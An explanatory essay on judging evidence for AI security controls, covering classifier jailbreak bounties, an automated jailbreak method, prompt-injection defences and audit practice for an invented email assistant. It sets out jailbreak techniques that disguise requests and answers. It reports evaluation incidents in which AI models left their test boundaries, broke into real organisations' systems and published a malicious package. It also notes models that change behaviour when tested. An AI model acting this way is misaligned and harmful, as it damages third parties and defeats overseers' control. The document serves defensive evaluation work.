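One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this as a failure of the classifier. But the error created a new way to attack the complete system, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

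In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two days. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case.

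The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them.

The demonstration contradicts the bounty less than it may seem to. If each participant had the same 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a bounty with 183 active participants would find none about 58% of the time. This comparison is rough because the versions and questions differed, but it shows that thousands of hours without a success were compatible with a weakness that a slightly larger group would find.

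*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the older design and three successors. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in these tests |
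|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first screen | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None at full detail |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

Attackers beat the older design with two new kinds of attack on the same route. In one, they scattered a request across harmless-looking text. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. A model's score on a science test fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two results suggests that an attacker could find a version that weakens the model less.

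The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, a large practical improvement on the prototype. Its low vulnerability rate is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because it rests on a single finding. If attempts are independent, a system as vulnerable as the two-stage version would produce one finding or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, and a system as vulnerable as the older design would do so about 12% of the time.

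A footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore did not extend beyond its participants to better-equipped attackers.

Anthropic wrote in its summary of the new work that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version. It also wrote that the first system's universal jailbreak was found in "a bug bounty program", but according to the 2025 account, it was found in the public demonstration. Anyone who cites these results should therefore name the test as well as the system.

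On 17 February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack took about 660,000 queries, and the only feedback it needed was whether the system had blocked each one. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard of its bounty. AISI doesn't identify which version of the classifiers it attacked, so the result may not apply to the newest version.

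The method required considerable expertise. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, so this result doesn't necessarily refute its narrower claim. AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a system that judges each request separately has trouble stopping such an attack. A burst of 660,000 related queries should be much easier to notice than any single query.

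### Herley's objection and a reply

Successful attacks on these classifiers showed that they could be defeated, but unsuccessful campaigns left open whether they were secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this asymmetry is inherent in computer security, because no observation can establish that an arbitrary system is secure.

In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley also argues that a claim that a control is necessary can't be refuted, although an attack can refute a claim that certain controls are sufficient. Suppose a consultant tells the invented company that no email assistant is secure without a second detector. To refute this, the company would have to show that an assistant without one is secure, which it can't do. According to the abstract on Microsoft's page for the paper, the response to new information can therefore only "ratchet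 upward". Organisations keep adding controls and have no evidence that would let them remove any.

The best reply is to make bounded claims about stated attackers, as the company does for its classifier. A campaign can support or undermine claims like these. Böhme similarly proposes that security certificates give statistical guarantees and clearly state the conditions under which they hold.

A bounded claim also lets the company test whether it can remove a control. The company can switch off the second detector in a test copy and have equally skilled testers attack both versions. If the success rates are about the same, the detector adds little against attackers of that kind. A consultant could still say that the detector might stop other attackers, and Herley would be right that no test can refute this. But the company can ask which attackers the consultant means and test against them.

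*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories develop through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who found a similar process in mathematics. The paper proposes that security claims should develop in the same way, with each counterexample leading to a better claim. For Constitutional Classifiers, a better claim after 2026 would specify whether the attacker has automated tools and how many queries the system allows before it intervenes.

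This reply does not answer one of Herley's points. Testing can establish how a system performs against a described attacker, but someone still has to judge whether real attackers fit that description. Threat reports and telemetry inform that judgement but don't settle it.

### Reaching further than the known attacks

The company can partly simulate untried attacks by hiding some known ones from the engineers while they build the defence. The regression suite already includes some variants that the engineers don't see. A harder test is to withhold an entire family of attacks, such as every attack that relies on disguised text.

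Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built from techniques and text changes that they had left out of the training data. The classifiers stopped more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the same team built the defence and the test, so the people who designed the classifiers knew about the attacks.

The invented company could withhold each attack family in turn. Suppose its past attacks fall into six families, and engineers train six copies of the classifier, each with a different family left out. The copies miss 3%, 4%, 6%, 9%, 22% and 40% of attacks from the family they never saw (invented figures). The average is 14%, but the spread is more informative because the next new technique could resemble the easy families or the hard ones. An undiscovered family may well be harder than these six, since somebody managed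 to find all of them.

New testers can check the Good-Turing assumption more directly. A team that attacks the same system for months will run out of ideas, and fewer techniques will appear only once. The estimate then falls even if the system is no safer. The company can bring in people who have never seen its list and sort their successes by the same definitions. If 10 of their 50 successes use techniques that aren't on the list (invented figures), the surprise rate is 20%, far above the predicted 3%, so the old testers were evidently not a good sample of possible attackers.

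Cunningham and colleagues used a version of this check, measuring their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. Separating by person is stricter than separating by prompt, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. But when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that gave the best result on the test set itself, which somewhat inflates the measured success rate. The effect was probably small for their best combination, because equal weights worked almost as well.

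Open bounties bring in even more attackers, but the rules affect what participants find. Anthropic's first bounty paid for any answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for something stronger. The invented company would have to build a test copy with dummy mail before it could run an open bounty. It should also pay a few specialists who have their own automated tools, given what such people found in the two-stage version of Anthropic's classifiers.

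All these methods sample more attacks, whereas a permission rule enforced outside the model limits what a successful attack can do, even if it uses a technique nobody has invented yet. Engineers can list the functions that send files out and check that each one passes through the rule, although they can't list every sentence an attacker might write.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea. In its system, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives, so an instruction planted in that text can't add a step. Another model reads the outside text but has no access to tools. Ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before a tool may use it.

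This protection has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the security rules and keep them current, and if they require approval too often, users will get back into the habit of clicking "yes". Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" are also hard to handle, because the steps depend on text that is withheld from the planning model. The design restricts the assistant's actions but not what it writes, so a hostile email can still cause a misleading summary, which may persuade the user to take an action that the assistant was blocked from taking.

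A guarantee of this kind also holds only for the design as specified. Böhme recalls that in 2017 a hacker stole $31 million through Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw in the implementation of a protocol that experts had formally verified. The invented company's permission rule could have a similar flaw, so the company should give its testers the source code and pay them to find a way out that the rule doesn't cover.

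## Assembling the evidence file and judging it

In July 2027, the invented company wants to show a customer that its three controls worked from January to June. The customer sends an assessor who took no part in the tests. The assessor needs to trace each figure back to the emails behind it, repeat some of the tests and decide how far the results support the claims. (All details and figures for the email assistant are again invented.)

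### What goes into the file

An attack success rate means little without its procedure and scoring rule. Kaur adds that interpreting it also requires knowing the assumed attacker and how testers sampled their attempts. An assessor can therefore do little with "7.3% got past the classifier" alone.

| Item | Contents | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim for each control, dated before the tests | Whether the company moved a limit after seeing the results |
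| Versions | Model, standing instructions, classifier and permission rule, with the date of every change | Which results apply to the version that staff used |
| Harness configuration | Software version, network access, tools and memory settings | Whether another team could rebuild the test |
| Attacker's access and effort | What the testers knew and saw, their hours, emails and computing costs | Whether they match the attacker in the claim |
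| Raw transcripts | Every email, each control's verdict and every tool call | Whether the summary figures are right |
| Scoring rule | The rule, the code that applies it and the sample that people checked by hand | Whether a second person would reach the same score |
| Failures | Every successful attack and every excluded run, with reasons | Whether the company left out awkward results |
| Fixes and retests | The repair for each failure and its results on hidden variants | Whether the repair stops more than the original wording |
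| Telemetry | Logs, alerts and decisions for the whole period, with seeded attacks listed separately | Whether the controls ran throughout |
| Known gaps | Untested routes, missing logs and attackers outside the claim | What the results leave open |

The PCAOB recommends a walkthrough, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin into the company's records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. The assessor can do this with one of the 44 adaptive emails that got past the classifier. The assessor should be able to trace that email through the file to its transcript, the version of the classifier it faced, the score, the repair and the retest. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to make sure evidence links past audit results and model changes, and that developers document what changed between versions.

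A walkthrough can't reveal a campaign that the company left out of the file. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a complete list of the AI models developed in the period and compare it with the training logs. The assessor can adapt this by comparing the list of campaigns with the testers' invoices and the model supplier's bills. If the test copy was heavily used for a week in May and the file has no campaign for that week, the company needs to explain the gap.

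The company may also offer summaries but refuse to hand over the transcripts. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors who face restrictions on their work must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The assessor should follow the same rule and give no verdict, since "partly supported" would suggest that someone had examined the evidence. Privacy is a weak reason to refuse if the test copy contains only dummy mail.

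### Arguing from several sources to one conclusion

The file still needs an argument connecting its contents to a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kaur distinguishes between judging whether several kinds of evidence together justify using a system, which is the purpose of a safety case, and judging how much each piece is worth.

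The company wants to conclude that no outsider could make the assistant send a file to an unapproved recipient between January and June. This follows if four things were true throughout:

1. Every tool that can send a file goes through the permission rule.
2. The rule blocks every recipient who isn't on the approved list.
3. The rule was running whenever the assistant sent something.
4. An attacker couldn't get an address onto the list.

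The source code and an inventory of tools support the first statement, and direct tests support the second. For the third, engineers can compare the rule's log with the mail server's. The fourth needs a record of who added each address and why. The conclusion depends on all four, so more direct tests won't help if nobody has made the inventory.

This argument leaves out the classifier, which reduces the number of attacks that reach the permission rule and matters most when the rule can't stop an attack because the attacker controls an approved supplier's mailbox. The PCAOB allows one control to compensate for a weakness in another only if the compensating control is precise enough to prevent a serious error. The permission rule meets that standard when the file would go to a stranger, but not when it would go to a supplier whose mailbox was hijacked. The PCAOB also judges a weakness by whether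 it could reasonably lead to harm, so a weak classifier is still a weakness even if no file has left.

Sources support one another most when they could fail for different reasons. If three clean results are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the value calculated earlier for one clean campaign, the ratios multiply to 0.125. An initial 50% probability that the system is weak then falls to about 11%. If all three results come from the same attacks, the second and third may only repeat the first. The combined ratio could then stay near 0.5, and the probability would fall only to about 33%.

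The company could easily make this mistake. Its engineers might use the same list of 40 known techniques to train the classifier, build the regression suite and write the seeded attacks. All three sources could then show excellent results whether or not an attack missing from the list could get past the classifier and the monitoring. Their agreement would therefore be no evidence that such an attack would fail.

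Kaur makes a similar point about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. If every source of evidence depends on that one strategy, combining the sources can't provide more information than the strategy lets through. Rescoring or regrouping the same results doesn't help either.

The assessor can look for a shared weakness by asking who wrote the attacks behind each source and whether they had seen the list. The assessor then crosses out everything that came from the list and sees what still supports the claim. In this file, the checks on the permission rule still count because they don't depend on how an attacker words an email. The new testers' results also still count, but against the company, because 10 of their 50 successes used techniques that weren't on the list.

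Some sources will seem to disagree. The classifier missed 4% of the seeded attacks (2 of 50) but 7.3% of the adaptive emails. The assessor should use 7.3% as the miss rate, because the claim is about attackers who adapt and the seeds are a static test set. This applies even though the company might prefer to quote the 4%, which is under its 5% limit. The assessor should use the seeds as evidence that the classifier was working on live mail.

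### When evidence expires

Financial auditors often test a control some months before the date their opinion covers. They must then decide what further evidence they need for the remaining time, a step the PCAOB calls roll-forward. The decision depends on the control's risks and earlier results, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the remaining period, and any significant changes since the test. When these factors indicate a low risk, asking the staff may be enough.

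The company ran its red-team campaign in March, and its claims cover the period up to 30 June. The classifier needs a new campaign because its earlier result was poor, three months of that period remained, and engineers have since changed the software. The permission rule passed its tests and its code hasn't changed, so benchmarking it and reading the later logs should be enough.

The 7.3% describes the classifier before the repair, because the testers attacked it before engineers fixed it. The repaired version is probably better, but the company can't claim a lower rate until skilled testers have attacked that version too. The PCAOB lets auditors ignore a superseded control if its replacement has run for long enough to test, because their opinion covers a single date. This company's claim covers six months, so it can't ignore the old version.

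| Event | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Tests of the model's behaviour and of the complete system | Direct tests of the permission rule | The whole regression suite and fresh adaptive attacks |
| The assistant gets a new tool | The inventory of ways to send a file | Classifier results for existing routes | The rule through the new tool, and attacks through anything new that the assistant reads |
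| Engineers retrain the classifier | Its miss and false-alarm rates | Tests of the rule and of alert timing | Hidden variants, ordinary mail and adaptive attacks |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Conclusions about attackers who can now use it | Logs of how the controls operated | The published attack and adapted versions, with a search of past logs |

A newly published attack is easy to overlook because nothing inside the company has changed, and the PCAOB's fourth factor covers only changes in the company's own controls. For example, once the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers was public, earlier bounties were weaker evidence of how the classifiers would hold up against well-equipped attackers, even if the classifiers were the same. The company should add a fifth factor to its review to cover what attackers can do now that they couldn't do at the time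 of the test.

The PCAOB's call for unpredictable testing applies to dates as well as attacks. If the same two testers arrive every March, engineers can make the classifier stricter in February and relax it in April when staff complain about missing mail. The assessor can check for this by comparing the settings on test days with those for the rest of the year. The company could avoid suspicion by letting someone outside the engineering team choose the date and keep it secret.

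### Whether the testers are reliable

Auditors who want to use someone else's work have to judge that person's competence and objectivity. The PCAOB doesn't allow a high level of one to make up for a low level of the other, so an assessor can't rely on a skilled tester whose fee depends on a clean report, or on an honest beginner. The assessor can judge competence from the tester's campaigns against the known-vulnerable reference, but has to judge objectivity from the contract and correspondence.

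The assessor should find out who chose the testers, whether their fee or next contract depends on the result, and whether the company could stop the campaign or edit the report. The assessor should also check who holds the transcripts, because a company with the only copy can remove the embarrassing ones. Almost all testers are paid, and payment alone doesn't make their work worthless. A fixed fee, a right to report every failure and a second copy of the transcripts would reduce the pressure on the testers.

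The largest AI companies have these problems too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power, potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. Executives of six companies have since promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the promise is voluntary. Readers also can't learn much from the word "independent" unless they know who selects, pays and can dismiss the evaluator.

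Even an independent tester can find only what its access allows. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

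The PCAOB expects auditors to do more of the work themselves as the risk associated with a control rises. The customer's assessor should therefore personally try to get a few messages past the permission rule, and can rely more on the testers' reports for less important controls.

### The evaluation failures of 2026

Honest and capable testers can still have a faulty harness. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model got into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

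Each model was supposed to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access. But the environment, which belonged to an outside testing firm called Irregular, was misconfigured, which left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs.
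- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the target was real.

Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration before the review. It acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, could have exposed the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

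The count later rose to four because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These contained an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. The figure of three in 141,006 came from one incomplete search, so it should not be read as a failure rate.

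Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, partly because the models had written that everything was a simulation. It later reran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and concluded that they had interpreted the evidence with bias and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. An assessor could make the same mistake if the file contains only the company's interpretation, so the file should record the models' actions separately from any explanation of them.

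Other clients of Irregular had similar incidents. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said that a model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta blamed an intrusion by one of its models on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told them that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

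Irregular's later account is less clear about how far the issue extended. As quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the company attributed the activity to "a single evaluation scenario" and argued that the cases weren't materially separate. But Anthropic reports that each of its three original incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both can be true if Irregular means a shared environment rather than one exercise. This matters to clients because a fault in a shared environment could affect many more of them than a fault in one exercise, which affects only those who used it.

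Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It also declined to say whether other clients were affected, as The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's account. He criticised it for omitting dates, the names of the people responsible for the repairs, and criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked.

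### What a buyer needs to find out later

Suppose the invented company's testers rented their harness, and in October 2027 its owner discovers that one version dropped attachments from test emails. Any attack hidden in an attachment would have counted as a failure without ever reaching the assistant. The company has to find out whether its March campaign used that version. Working backwards from this question, each run needs a record of:

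- its identifier, date and harness version
- the network access and tools that were actually available
- the intended targets, and the real addresses to which their names led
- the versions and settings of the model and controls
- whether other customers' tests used the same environment or services
- where the transcripts and network logs are.

A commentary in SC Media, a security publication, recommends a similar record and two additions to the contract. The testing firm should have to tell a customer about a serious defect in any environment used for that customer's runs, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. The customer should also have the right to ask which of its past runs used the faulty configuration. Under many existing contracts, the firm only has to report problems that involved the customer's own data or test, so the invented company might never hear about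 the missing attachments.

Before each run, the harness should try to reach an outside address and save the result. It should also send a harmless email with an attachment and check that it arrives. A written promise that "the environment is isolated" is not enough, because everyone involved in Anthropic's tests believed that too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, monitor runs live and confirm that each task can be solved. An agent that can't complete its task may leave the test's boundaries to look for another way.

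The testing firm has to keep these records long enough for defects to surface, which can take months. Anthropic's January incident surfaced only in August. If the invented company learns that its March runs were affected, it can use the transcripts to identify the attacks with missing attachments and repeat only those. Without transcripts, it would have to withdraw the whole campaign from the file.

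### The verdicts on the email assistant

Suppose the assessor has full access and finds no sign of a faulty harness. Engineers tested the permission rule through every sending tool and found no way past it. They also checked six months of messages against the dated history of the approved list and found no unapproved recipient. The rule blocked 12 messages, including some from the engineers' tests. Each block raised an alert within five minutes and led to a recorded decision within a day, but no block happened on a weekend.

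The verdict on the classifier is "not shown" rather than "refuted" because two trials leave its true miss rate uncertain. The verdict on the permission rule doesn't cover files sent to an approved supplier whose mailbox an attacker controls.

| Control | Claim | Evidence offered | Main weakness | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Misses at most 5% of testers' hostile emails and holds back at most 0.1% of legitimate mail | 44 of 600 adaptive emails got through (7.3%), and the classifier flagged 48 of 50 seeded attacks | The miss rate is above the limit and predates the repair, and the company has only assumed the false-alarm rate | Not shown | New testers attack the repaired version, and engineers run ordinary mail through it at the same settings |
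| Permission rule | No message reaches a recipient who isn't on the approved list | No way past the rule in direct tests, and no unapproved recipient in six months of logs | The result depends on a complete inventory of sending tools | Supported | Testers with the source code look for a way out that the inventory missed |
| Alert | Every block raises an alert within five minutes, and reviewers decide on 95% within 24 hours and all within 72 hours, weekends included | 12 blocks, 12 prompt alerts and 12 decisions within a day | No block happened on a weekend, and the times don't show whether the decisions were right | Partly supported | Engineers trigger blocks at random times, including weekends, and check the decisions |
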